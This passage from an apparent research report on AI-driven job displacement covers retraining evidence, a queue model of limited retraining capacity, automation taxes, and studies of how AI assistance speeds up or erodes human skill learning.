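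The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Only about 5% of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's data received any training, while the others mostly got help finding a job, so it isn't surprising if they returned to the same kind of work. Hyman and colleagues studied people who did train. The studies also use different measures. Jacobs and Canedy look at how routine the new work is, while Hyman and colleagues look at how exposed it is to AI, and work can be both less routine and more exposed. A clerk who becomes a market analyst, for example, would do well on the first measure but might do worse on the second.

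The evidence suggests that training can move workers into jobs less exposed to AI, but that the American system rarely provides it. Many who do get training end up in low-paid support jobs, such as nursing assistant. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate by the economist David Deming that puts the share at about 40%. Participants can choose from more than 75,000 courses, and nobody publishes comparable data on how well these work.

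### When training works better

Average results understate the case for retraining because they include many courses with no connection to an employer. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, average scores for the 14 kinds of training ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, and employer-led courses, particularly apprenticeships, did best. Yet only 2% of WIOA training involved an apprenticeship in 2023–24, and less than 10% involved paid on-the-job training.

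Some of this success must come from selection, since employers take on the apprentices they like best. But apprentices also have advantages over students, because they already have a job when their training ends and they produce something while they learn. The economist Rachel Lipson, whose proposals Work Shift describes, considers apprenticeships one of the safer investments for young people. But she warns that governments may pay for training that firms would have provided anyway, and that job-specific skills can become obsolete.

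Economic conditions matter too, though researchers disagree about how. Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains when employers were short of workers, perhaps because employers are then more willing to hire someone with a new certificate and no experience. Card and colleagues found that programmes were more likely to help in a recession, perhaps because people give up less by going to class when they would have struggled to find work anyway.

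Partial automation could leave few openings for office workers while electricians are in severe shortage. A claims handler would then give up little by training as an electrician and would easily find work afterwards. Under these conditions, retraining could work better than it ever has in trials, provided displaced workers can learn the scarce occupation and demand for it lasts until they finish. If AI instead caused a general slump in hiring, new skills would do little to help workers find jobs.

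### How soon a course pays off

A retraining course is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it takes. By the estimates in the previous section, someone who makes a near move, such as from claims handling to advising bank customers, loses only four to seven months of output in total. They would lose more than that by taking a year-long full-time course, even if it worked perfectly. A short course or some help from the new employer makes more sense for these people.

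Workers who make far moves, by contrast, lose 15 to 25 months, more than half of it after they are hired. A good one-year course could avoid part of the loss after hiring, or open up an occupation that would otherwise stay closed, but it can't make the move quick. The people in Ohio who went to college took more than two years to out-earn those who didn't, and even Year Up's students spent a year on the course before they could start to benefit. In a three-year takeoff, much of the period would be over before most retrained workers became productive.

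Whether training is worth its cost also depends on how long partial automation lasts. At a gain of $1,000 a year, a $13,000 course takes 13 years to pay for itself, so programmes roughly break even only if the gains last for a large part of a career. If AI automates 10% of the remaining tasks each year, a task lasts ten years on average before it is automated. If the gain from a course ends at that point, it totals about $10,000, less than the course costs. If AI automates 30% a year, the total falls to about $3,300. A gain as large as Year Up's would still total around $27,500 at that rate, so very good courses could be worthwhile even in a fast takeoff, depending on what they cost.

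This calculation may be too pessimistic, because people can choose work that AI is unlikely to take over soon, where wages could rise steeply as other tasks become abundant. An additional electrician would then be worth far more to the economy than past trials suggest. But a shortage of electricians would also make each month in class a bigger loss to the economy. If apprentices do half as much work as a qualified electrician during a year of training, the economy loses six months of an electrician's work for each of them, compared with twelve for each full-time student.

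## What happens when displacement outruns retraining capacity

Retraining capacity is the number of workers whom training providers and employers can bring into new work each year. If AI displaces workers faster than that, they have to wait for a place, and the wait adds to their learning lag, τ. The formula hτ/(1 + hτ) leaves out this wait.

### A model with a queue

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models what happens when AI eventually automates a fixed share of tasks, ı̄, but can do so quickly or slowly. Each task employs one worker, so ı̄ is also the share of workers displaced. Adoption follows an S-curve, which is slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the end. If a is the fraction of ı̄ that firms have automated so far, its yearly growth is

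a′ = κ·a·(1 − a)

where κ sets the speed. Displacement per year is ı̄ times this amount. It is highest when firms are halfway, because a(1 − a) is then 1/4, so it peaks at ı̄κ/4.

Suppose AI eventually automates 30% of tasks. If κ is 0.5, firms need about nine years to go from 10% to 90% of that total, and displacement peaks at 0.3 × 0.5/4, or 3.75% of the workforce a year. If κ is 2, they need just over two years and displacement peaks at 15% a year, although the same number of people lose their tasks in both cases.

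Displaced workers in the model wait until they either retrain successfully or leave the labour force for good. Levy Yeyati proves that peak unemployment rises with κ and falls when people retrain faster, but doesn't estimate the peak. If AI eventually automates 35% of tasks and a fifth of those waiting retrain each year, the share of the working-age population that leaves for good rises from 3% when κ is 0.05 to 15% when κ is 1.2.

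In this model, the best adoption speed for society is a κ of 0.36, which takes adoption among firms from 10% to 90% in about 12 years. Levy Yeyati compares this with an illustrative market speed of 0.90, which takes about five years. Firms in the model adopt too fast because each one ignores the crowding and permanent exits that its layoffs cause. An older paper, *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), also found that unemployment changes most during the steep part of the S-curve.

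### What the results depend on

The best speed depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Levy Yeyati counts a year of permanent exit as five times as costly as a year of unemployment, and proposes setting the cost of exit to match the "observed" gap between the market speed and the best speed, but nobody can observe the best speed. The market speed of 0.90 is well above the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that Levy Yeyati takes from surveys of AI adoption. The best speed of 0.36 is inside that range, so firms may already be adopting AI at about the best speed.

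The model's retraining capacity grows with the queue rather than staying fixed, because each waiting person retrains at a constant yearly rate, r. In the example with 30% of tasks, if r is 0.2 and nobody gives up, an original calculation from the model's equations puts the queue's peak at 12% of the workforce when κ is 0.5 and at 21% when κ is 2. But the number of people retraining per year at the peak also rises, from 2.4% to 4.2% of the workforce, and the average wait is five years in both cases.

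Crowding therefore matters only because it discourages people. Levy Yeyati measures it as q, the number of people displaced per year divided by the number who retrain. This ratio depends on how fast the queue is growing rather than on its length. It is highest at the start, when hardly anyone is waiting, and not far above 1 when the queue is longest. So the model gives people at the back of a long queue less reason to give up than those who joined at the start, when they should have the most.

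The link between speed and permanent exit also turns out to rest on one assumption. In the version behind the paper's figures, the yearly rate at which waiting people give up is g₀ + b·q − c·w, or zero if that sum is negative. Here w is the wage in the work they are retraining for, and g₀, b and c are constants. If U people are waiting, the number who give up each year is

(g₀ − c·w)·U + (b/r) × (number displaced that year)

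Over the whole transition, the second term adds up to b/r times total displacement, however fast people are displaced. The first term's total doesn't depend on speed either, because r·U people retrain each year and w depends only on how many have retrained so far. If the rate could fall below zero, permanent exit would therefore be the same at every speed, roughly 3% with Levy Yeyati's numbers.

A negative rate would mean that people came back once the queue stopped growing. So faster adoption causes more permanent exit in these figures only because nobody who gives up returns. That may be true of many workers near retirement, like the older telephone operators, but others would probably come back if employers were desperate for staff.

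The model also assumes that wages in the remaining work fall as retrained people arrive, and it leaves out the extra demand that automation creates for that work. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that this overstates permanent exit. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is between 1.5 and 4 in this model but below 1 in Epoch AI's. If σ is below 1, the remaining tasks become scarce and better paid as AI spreads, which gives people a strong reason to keep trying to move into them.

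### A fixed number of places

Classrooms, instructors and employers willing to take trainees don't appear just because more people are waiting. Suppose instead that the economy has places for a fixed share of the workforce, C, each year. A backlog starts when displacement rises above C and stops growing when displacement falls back to C. Integrating the S-curve between those two moments gives

largest backlog = ı̄s − (2C/κ) × ln((1 + s)/(1 − s)), where s = √(1 − 4C/(ı̄κ))

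The first term is the share of workers displaced while the backlog is growing, and the second is the share who get retraining places in that time.

If 30% of workers lose their tasks and retraining places open for 2% of the workforce a year, then with a κ of 0.5, 20.5% of the workforce is displaced in 6.7 years. Places open for 13.4% in that time, which leaves 7.1% waiting. With a κ of 2, 27.9% is displaced in only 3.3 years and places open for 6.7%, which leaves 21.3% waiting. The table shows the largest backlog, as a share of the workforce, for other numbers of places.

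| Places per year | κ = 0.5 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the workforce | 15% | 25% |
| 2% | 7% | 21% |
| 4% | none | 15% |
| 8% | none | 7% |

If automation happens four times as fast, the economy needs four times as many places to keep the backlog the same.

With retraining places for 2% a year, the average wait is two years when κ is 0.5 and five and a half years when κ is 2. Someone who joins the queue at the worst moment of the fast transition waits almost 11 years. The backlog takes about 14 years to clear, although automation is nearly complete after three years.

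However, most displaced workers who make a near move don't need a retraining place. If only one in five displaced workers needs one, a capacity of 2% a year prevents any backlog at the slower speed, and at the faster speed the backlog peaks at less than 1% of the workforce. So whether capacity matters depends largely on how many people have to make a far move.

### Output during a backlog

Levy Yeyati studies welfare and mostly leaves productivity gains aside. Epoch's formula can cover them, because people waiting to retrain reduce total labour input, T, just as learners do. At the worst point of the fast transition, with retraining places for 2% a year, T is 21% lower than without a queue.

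If σ is 0.5 and AI labour is abundant, T is still about 56% higher than before automation. The slow transition, starting from the same point, would have raised T by only about 13% by then. The fast economy stays ahead until both backlogs have cleared. A shortage of retraining places reduces the gain from fast automation, but in this calculation it never makes slow automation better for output.

If workers leave the labour force permanently, this ranking could reverse in the long run. In Levy Yeyati's figures, labour force participation ends at 93.2% when κ is 0.15 and at 85.3% when κ is 1. Once both economies have finished automating, T would be about 8% lower in the faster one until young people trained for the remaining work replaced those who had left.

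These calculations also assume that somebody buys what the economy can produce. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) argues that the economy could contract if AI spreads quickly, institutions adapt slowly and governments redistribute too little.

### How many people could retrain in a year

American public programmes train very few people compared with these numbers. According to the US Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2024 Participants Served Among Core WIOA Programs*, the department's main programmes trained 109,506 adults, 37,119 dislocated workers and 34,956 young people in the year to June 2025. That is about 180,000 people, or 0.1% of the workforce. Only one in five dislocated workers in the programmes received any training.

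The US hasn't retrained people on a much larger scale before, either. Jacobs writes in *AI & the Retraining Challenge* that the first large federal retraining programme, which began in 1962, retrained 1.9 million people in a decade. That is about as many per year as the US retrains now, though the workforce was much smaller then.

Colleges also train displaced workers. In Ohio, they enrolled three times as many as the federal programme trained. If that ratio held nationally, colleges and the programme together would train about half a percent of the workforce a year.

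Employers probably have much more retraining capacity, but it's hard to measure because so much of their training is informal. Hiring gives a rough upper limit. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026) reports 5.365 million hires in October, or 3.4% of employment, which implies about 158 million jobs and 64 million hires a year. A peak displacement of 3.75% would be about 6 million people a year, and 15% would be about 24 million.

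Most people are hired for work they already know, so only a fraction of these hires count as retraining capacity. Among unemployed Americans who find a job, one in seven switches between cognitive and other occupations. If the same share applied to all hires, about 9 million people a year would switch, or nearly 6% of the workforce. But people move in both directions, so the net flow into growing occupations is much smaller. Employers might be able to absorb the slow transition but would struggle with the fast one.

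There is no sign of such a wave yet. Carter (2026), in *Job Market*, reports 1.567 million layoffs in October. At their peaks, the slow transition would add about half a million layoffs a month and the fast one about two million. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that hiring and layoff rates held steady that month, and that finance and professional services, where AI can do much of the work, led the rise in job openings.

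The largest new private effort is RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana. It started in June 2026 with over $500 million and partnerships with four states (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). By late October, companies and philanthropists had committed over $735 million towards a goal of $1 billion over several years (Allen, 2026, *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*).

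The Department of Labor's *PY2024 Annual Summary Report* puts the cost of training a dislocated worker at $7,285. At that price, $735 million would train about 100,000 people, roughly the number the slow transition would displace in six days at its peak. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) says RAISE US will test training models, support for people between jobs, and incentives for companies to retrain their own staff, then expand whatever works best. Because RAISE US doesn't plan to retrain everyone itself, its influence on public spending could matter far more than the training places it pays for.

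### The case for slowing automation

If retraining capacity can't keep up with displacement, governments could try to slow automation. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) argues that this can be worthwhile even for a government that doesn't care about inequality. Suppose a displaced claims handler expects to earn a good salary again in three years but can't borrow against it. Money is worth much more to them now than later. A firm deciding when to automate ignores this, so it automates too much, too early. A tax that delays some automation protects workers' incomes when they need it most.

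In their model of the US economy, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to reach its halfway point instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and future generations lose 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by 0.20%. To help displaced workers as much without the tax, the government would have to give each of them about $20,000 in wage supplements.

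In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) recommend similar taxes for a different reason, to share the losses of displaced workers more widely. They estimate that workers left routine jobs at a rate of only 2.7% a year, and that the best policy would have been to tax the automation of these jobs at 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, then gradually lower the tax.

Yet Lehr and Restrepo find no benefit from slowing technological progress itself. A modest tax on automation mainly prevents firms from using technology where it barely saves money, so society loses little output. Slower progress makes the technology more expensive everywhere, including where it is most useful. A tax on replacing workers with AI and a limit on developing better models could therefore slow automation equally but reduce output by very different amounts. Lehr and Restrepo would prefer to help displaced workers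 directly, but think it may be costly to identify who lost income because of technology.

Neither model limits the number of training places, and a queue for training would probably strengthen the case for a tax. Both models use data on the automation of routine jobs since the 1980s. That automation took decades, so the recommended tax rates may not suit a three-year transition. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) considers a case in which AI affects jobs as much by 2030 as earlier automation did over a much longer period. In that case, moving to other occupations makes up for only about a third of workers' relative wage losses, compared with about half for the earlier automation.

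### Expanding capacity instead

Governments could also fund more retraining places. In Levy Yeyati's model, the best speed of AI adoption rises with retraining capacity, so adding capacity reduces the need to slow adoption. Lehr and Restrepo's work on Colombia, which cut its tariffs within two years in the early 1990s, supports this reasoning. They conclude that the cuts were too fast for workers who changed jobs at a rate of 3% a year, but would have been justified at a rate of 20%.

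In the backlog table, the largest backlog is 21% when there are places for 2% of the workforce and κ is 2. A government could reduce it to 7% by slowing adoption to a κ of 0.5 or by raising the number of places to 8% of the workforce. The extra places would cost about $70 billion a year at the Labor Department's price, or $120 billion at the $13,000 per place in the randomised trials, and both figures are less than half a percent of US output. Slowing adoption would cost far more, because T would be more than a quarter lower three years into the transition. Adding places is clearly better if growth is the goal and money can buy the places.

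Even with more money, good training programmes may not expand quickly enough. The best ones took years to build relationships with employers, and the people who can teach a scarce occupation are usually those who can practise it. Suppose an occupation can take on one trainee for every four experienced workers, and training takes two years. Even if nobody retires, it can grow by only about 12% a year. Rapid expansion also makes the shortage worse at first, because an electrician who teaches full-time isn't wiring houses.

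Levy Yeyati therefore argues for building capacity before displacement peaks. In the fast transition, doubling retraining places from 2% to 4% after 3.3 years would come too late to lower the backlog's peak, but it would still clear the backlog in about nine years instead of 14. Governments that expand early risk paying for places nobody needs, or for training in the wrong occupations. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify failing to help workers now.

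More retraining places also won't help if too many displaced workers are competing for too few jobs. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether this crowding holds down their new wages. If it does, people who lose the same kind of job at the same time should face similar wage losses, whoever employed them. If the losses instead depend on how the former employer used AI, it is more likely that the workers' skills have lost value, which less competition for jobs wouldn't restore.

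### Whether firms slow down by themselves

A shortage of trained people slows automation if firms need those people to use AI. An insurer can't hand its paperwork to an AI system until some of its staff know how to check the results. But learning to do this takes weeks or months of work, so the delay should be short.

A shortage of electricians doesn't stop an insurer from laying off claims handlers. Displaced claims handlers might accept lower pay, which would make automation less profitable, but this matters little if AI is very cheap. If a claims handler costs $30 an hour and AI does the same work for $1, the insurer still saves $19 an hour after wages fall by a third. Meanwhile, electricians' high wages give other firms a stronger reason to automate electrical work too.

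Firms also have little reason to consider the sales lost when displaced workers spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of N similar firms. Each automated task saves the firm an amount s but reduces spending on the industry's products by ℓ. The firm bears only ℓ/N of that loss, and its competitors bear the rest. With the paper's illustrative numbers and many competitors, firms automate twice as many tasks as would maximize their combined profits.

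A retraining backlog would increase ℓ, the spending an industry loses for each displaced worker, because displaced workers would take longer to earn a wage again. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income and spend half of their income in the industry. If they recovered nothing, ℓ would rise by 15% of a worker's wage. But in an industry with 100 firms, the firm that laid the worker off would bear only 0.15% of the wage, far too little to deter the layoff.

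Scarcity gives firms a better reason to retrain their own staff, which keeps those workers out of the queue for public retraining. If public programs have places for 2% of the workforce a year, firms would have to retrain 47% of the people they displace at the peak of the slow transition, and 87% at the peak of the fast one, to prevent a backlog. Firms could probably do this for people who will take new jobs in the same firm, but it is less likely for people who have to change industries, since an insurer, for example, has few openings for electricians.

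## How AI itself speeds up or hinders human learning

Nearly all the estimates of the learning lag, τ, come from people who learned without AI. The weavers, the telephone operators and the German workers whose plants closed learned only from colleagues, teachers and their own mistakes. Someone who retrains today can ask an AI system to explain a wiring diagram, which could speed up learning, but can also have it do the homework, which could slow learning down. The old estimates could therefore be too long or too short for today's workers.

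### AI as a teacher

A good tutor notices what a learner has misunderstood and explains it differently. Few adults who change occupation can afford one, but AI offers something similar at very little cost. Some of the best evidence that AI tutoring helps comes from students rather than workers.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly allowed or prohibited AI, then tested everyone without it. Students allowed AI averaged 63.5% and the others 56.3%. On another test a week later, the averages were 53.9% and 50.0%. Both groups had spent about the same time learning, so the students allowed AI learned more per hour, which would shorten τ.

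Students who mainly asked AI for explanations did better than the control group on both tests. Those who had it write for them initially handed in better essays, but lost this advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. Only 9% of users, probably fewer than ten people, had AI write for them. They also chose to use it that way, so they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

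*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a school experiment by Bastani and co-authors that gives stronger evidence on this point, because the researchers decided what the AI would do. High school students with an ordinary chatbot got 48% better grades on maths practice, but 17% worse grades on an exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers also improved practice grades and didn't lower exam grades, though it apparently didn't raise exam grades much either.

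In the most relevant workplace experiment, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*) gave a randomly chosen two thirds of 133 patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant for three months. According to *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox* (Lichtenberg, 2026), outside lawyers graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. After 90 days, the assistant raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move an average lawyer to about the 65th percentile.

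The lawyers then reviewed a patent application without AI. Among those with at least seven years' experience, lawyers who had been using the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not, according to a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). Junior lawyers who had used it scored no higher on average. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that both high and low scores were more common among these juniors, so some may have learned from the assistant while others relied on it to do their thinking.

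The evidence on juniors is weak. Only 24 of them took the review test, and only seven of those had worked without AI, so chance could easily hide a gain as large as the seniors'. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole study, and Google paid for it (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*).

If the result holds up, AI is a better teacher for people who already know their field. It would then help people learn new tools or move to similar jobs more than it would help them move to very different ones, because an experienced claims handler who becomes an electrician is a beginner again. Some evidence points the other way. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, a 2026 experiment, less educated adults kept a modest part of their gains when they lost access to AI. But the test came immediately afterwards and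 didn't require a new task, so it doesn't show lasting learning. Call-centre agents also kept some of their gains during software outages.

Even an excellent tutor shortens only part of the lag. Workers spend some of it looking for a job, and in a far move more than half of it comes after they are hired, when they need practice more than explanations.

### Work that takes less skill

AI can also shorten the lag by reducing what people have to learn. Early users of language models had to cut long documents into pieces, write elaborate instructions, and build extra software to pass the right piece to the model. Newer models can take in much longer documents and need far less instruction. A claims handler who spent weeks in 2024 learning to feed a policy to a chatbot section by section had an advantage over colleagues at the time, but someone who starts now needs little of that knowledge.

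Estimates from a year or two ago of how long people take to learn a tool may therefore be too high. The study of Claude Code sessions fits this, since people who knew their subject but weren't programmers did nearly as well as software professionals. But the weavers took longer to learn once they had a third loom to supervise, which is a reason not to extrapolate too far.

Better tools may also let people do work from another occupation without learning much of it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave management consultants ChatGPT and some training, then asked them to do three data-science tasks that neither they nor ChatGPT could do alone. They did better on all three than consultants without ChatGPT, though not as well as data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they seemed to know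 no more than the other consultants.

This mostly helps output, because the learning lag ends when someone becomes productive with the tools available at work, whether or not they could manage without them. If a consultant can do useful data analysis after a short course, a shortage of data analysts starts to ease within weeks.

The benefit may not last, because when AI makes an occupation so easy that almost anyone can do it, AI may soon be able to do it without people. A displaced worker who picks an occupation because it has become easy to enter could be picking one of the next to be automated.

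### Learning less by doing less

People learn much of what they know about a job by doing it badly at first. If AI does the difficult part, the work may get done sooner, but the worker misses the practice.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers worked on two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

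Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. They watched recordings of every session and found six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code they received, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people left most of the writing or debugging to AI, and averages ranged from 24% to 39%. The groups were small and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have both asked more questions and remembered more.

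Experiments with simpler tasks had similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had done 12 fraction problems with AI then solved fewer problems without it and skipped more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who did more of the work on logic puzzles themselves while AI was available improved more. People also asked for AI help less often when it was made to cost more, so employers who want staff to practise may not have to ban AI.

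Experienced people could lose skills too. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, describes a study of hospitals that introduced AI to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and had no randomised control group, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall.

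All these studies test people after taking the tool away, but most workers will keep it. Losing a skill does the economy little harm if a machine reliably supplies it, as with mental arithmetic, but it lowers output if people need the skill to notice the machine's errors or to do the remaining tasks. In the claims office, new staff who have never read a claim form closely may not notice when AI misreads one, and they may handle disputes worse because they never learned how claims go wrong.

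Checking AI's work may not give people enough practice either. *The Capability Transfer* describes an experiment in which people could decline to answer. They did so 35% of the time without AI, but only 1% of the time when AI advice appeared automatically, although nearly all of that advice was wrong. At work, AI advice is usually right, so following it makes sense in each case, but someone who always follows it gets no practice at deciding.

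Yao's own study roughly estimates the effect over several years. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so the study looks for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT came out, users with clearly stronger signs (by one standard deviation) improved by about 6% less than average. The study found no clear difference among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. The 6% effect is much smaller than the short experiments might suggest, though Yao's indirect measure of AI use could understate the true effect.

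### Careers without junior work

Lost practice could do more damage if AI takes over the tasks through which juniors become seniors. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people start as workers, learn from their tasks, and become managers once they have enough skill. Workers learn at a rate proportional to the number of different tasks left to them. Managers use their skill, together with AI, to create new tasks.

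In an invented example, junior lawyers at a firm do 100 kinds of task and need six years to become good enough for promotion. If AI takes over 40 of these tasks, the juniors learn at 60% of the old rate and need ten years. But if AI also helps senior lawyers offer new services that create 60 new kinds of junior task, the juniors have 120 kinds to learn from and need only five years.

When on-the-job learning is important enough, the model can settle into either of two states with the same technology. In the first, skilled managers create many tasks, and juniors learn from these and become skilled managers themselves. In the second, AI does most of the junior work, so few people learn enough to create new tasks. Cheaper AI speeds up learning in the first state but slows it down in the second, where it can lead to what Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap", in which nobody learns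 on the job.

Firms have little reason to avoid the trap. A firm that trains a junior can't stop them from taking their skills to a competitor. Profits are also about the same inside the trap as outside it, so workers bear most of the loss. Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising spending on new ones at the same rate. A general tax on AI could backfire because it would also discourage managers from creating new tasks.

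The model describes the states an economy could end up in, but not how long it takes to reach them or which is more likely. It also counts different tasks, not the hours spent on each. A junior who no longer proofreads contracts has more time to sit in on negotiations, and could learn that part of the job sooner.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, does put a number on the loss. In Ide's model, novices do routine tasks for experts and pick up tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can't easily write down. Automating the routine tasks means fewer novices spend time with experts. If AI automates a share a of entry-level tasks, long-run growth in output per person falls by

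100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/N)] percentage points a year

Here g is the growth rate before AI, x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, θ measures how widely experts differ in skill, and N is the number of years people spend as novices, and also the number they then spend as experts. Ide uses 2% for g, 65% for x, 0.5 for θ and 20 years for N, which simplifies the formula to 102 × [1 − (1 − 0.42a)^(1/40)]. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35.

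These losses are small compared with the growth rates in models of takeoff, but they accumulate. In Ide's scenario with 30% automation, output is 7% higher after ten years than without AI, but about 20% lower after a century. At 0.35 points a year, the loss would take at least 20 years to cancel the initial gain. Ide calls this an illustration, not a forecast, and leaves out new kinds of junior job and any help AI gives to innovation. In an extension of the model, AI assistants supply experts with some of the knowledge they didn't learn when young, but also give novices less reason to learn it.

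### Are junior jobs disappearing?

Young people in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks have clearly fared worse in recent years than their older colleagues. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in these occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, even after accounting for problems at particular firms, while employment of experienced workers was stable. Lee (2026), in *신입 채용 감소, AI 때문인가 경기 때문인가*, a Korean review of the evidence, reports that the gap had reached 19% in an August 2026 update.

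Lee also cites Bank of Korea figures showing that South Korea lost 285,000 jobs held by young people between June 2022 and June 2026, 94% of them in industries highly exposed to AI. In the same industries, people in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs. South Korea has fewer young people every year, so part of the fall would have happened without AI.

AI is unlikely to explain all of this. According to Lee, the New York Fed found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI had started to fall before ChatGPT's release. Lee concludes that the economy and AI are both responsible. The change can be small even in the junior roles closest to what AI does well. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, checked the acknowledgements of 11,718 economics papers. The share that thanked a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% after. Research takes years to publish,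 though, so these papers may not yet reflect the newest tools.

*The Capability Transfer* reports that IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the US in 2026, partly so that it would have enough senior staff later. The new jobs involve less coding and more work with customers.

Hiring fewer juniors would hold back output only slowly, because newcomers make up only about 13% of the workforce after five years. If an occupation hired 19% fewer newcomers over those five years, its workforce would be about 2.5% smaller, and nearly all the missing workers would still have been fairly junior. A shortage of senior workers would come later, when the missing recruits would have had ten or fifteen years of experience.

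### Skills that lose their value

Fast progress in AI can also discourage people from learning at all. Suppose learning a skill takes six months, in which the learner produces nothing, and then raises their output by a fraction b for as long as the skill is useful. Learning it pays off for the economy if

b × (months of use) > 6

The skill has to raise output by more than 10% if it is useful for five years, and by more than 50% if it is useful for only one year. Few skills raise output by more than 50%.

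Nobody knows how long a skill will last, and it may lose its value before the learner has finished. Suppose skills become useless at a constant yearly rate d, so that a skill lasts another 1/d years on average, and that people stop learning a skill as soon as it becomes useless. If learning takes n years, b then has to exceed e^(dn) − 1. For a skill that lasts five years on average, the threshold is still about 10%. For one that lasts a year on average, it rises from 50% to 65%.

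Learning a tool usually passes this test easily. If learning it takes two weeks of work time and the tool is useful for a year, the tool only has to raise output by about 4% to make up for the lost work. Displaced workers who can't find other work also give up little output by studying, so the economy as a whole can gain even when they learn a short-lived skill. The training may not seem worthwhile to them if they have to pay for the course themselves. People who would have to leave decent jobs to train for something better are the most likely to be put off.

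Experience makes people more reluctant to switch. In a 1996 model by the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Yaw Nyarko, people become more productive with a technology as they learn about it, but can carry only part of that knowledge over to a better one. Suppose a perfectly trained person produces 100 units a day with the old tool and 120 with the new one. Switching means losing some output at first, because part of the new tool is unfamiliar to everyone:

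| | With the old tool | On first switching | After mastering the new tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 | 90 | 120 |
| Beginner | 50 | 60 | 120 |

If both look only at what they would produce right away, the expert stays with the old tool and the beginner switches. The beginner eventually produces 120, while the expert still produces 100. An expert who planned further ahead would switch if the new tool were going to last, but not if another one would replace it before the later gains made up for the early losses.

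Simpler AI tools take less time to learn, but expecting them can also make it sensible to put off learning. Suppose learning to supervise AI agents takes three months of working time now, but better software will cut that to two weeks next year. Someone who waits saves two and a half months of working time but loses a year of higher output, so waiting is better unless the agents raise the person's output by more than about 20%. This may be one reason why people use AI at work far less than its abilities would allow.

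When AI tools change often, workers also have to keep relearning them. If every worker loses two weeks of output a year to learning new versions, the economy's output stays about 4% lower than it would otherwise be. The loss would be smaller if most knowledge carried over from one version to the next, as knowledge of insurance does when a claims office changes its software.

### The combined effect on the learning lag

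Nobody has measured the combined effect, but the slowest far move in the earlier estimates illustrates the possible range. Its lag was 25 months, made up of 12 months out of work or in training and about 13 months of output lost in the new job. Suppose better teaching cuts the 12 months by a quarter, and simpler work halves the initial shortfall in the new job. Suppose also that lost practice makes people take two thirds longer to catch up, as in the law firm that lost 40 of its 100 junior tasks. The last column shows the loss in effective labour if AI automates 10% of the remaining tasks each year and every displaced worker makes this kind of move.

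| | Learning lag (τ) | Loss of effective labour |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 25 months | 17% |
| Better teaching and simpler work | 15 months | 11% |
| Lost practice | 33 months | 22% |
| All three | 20 months | 14% |

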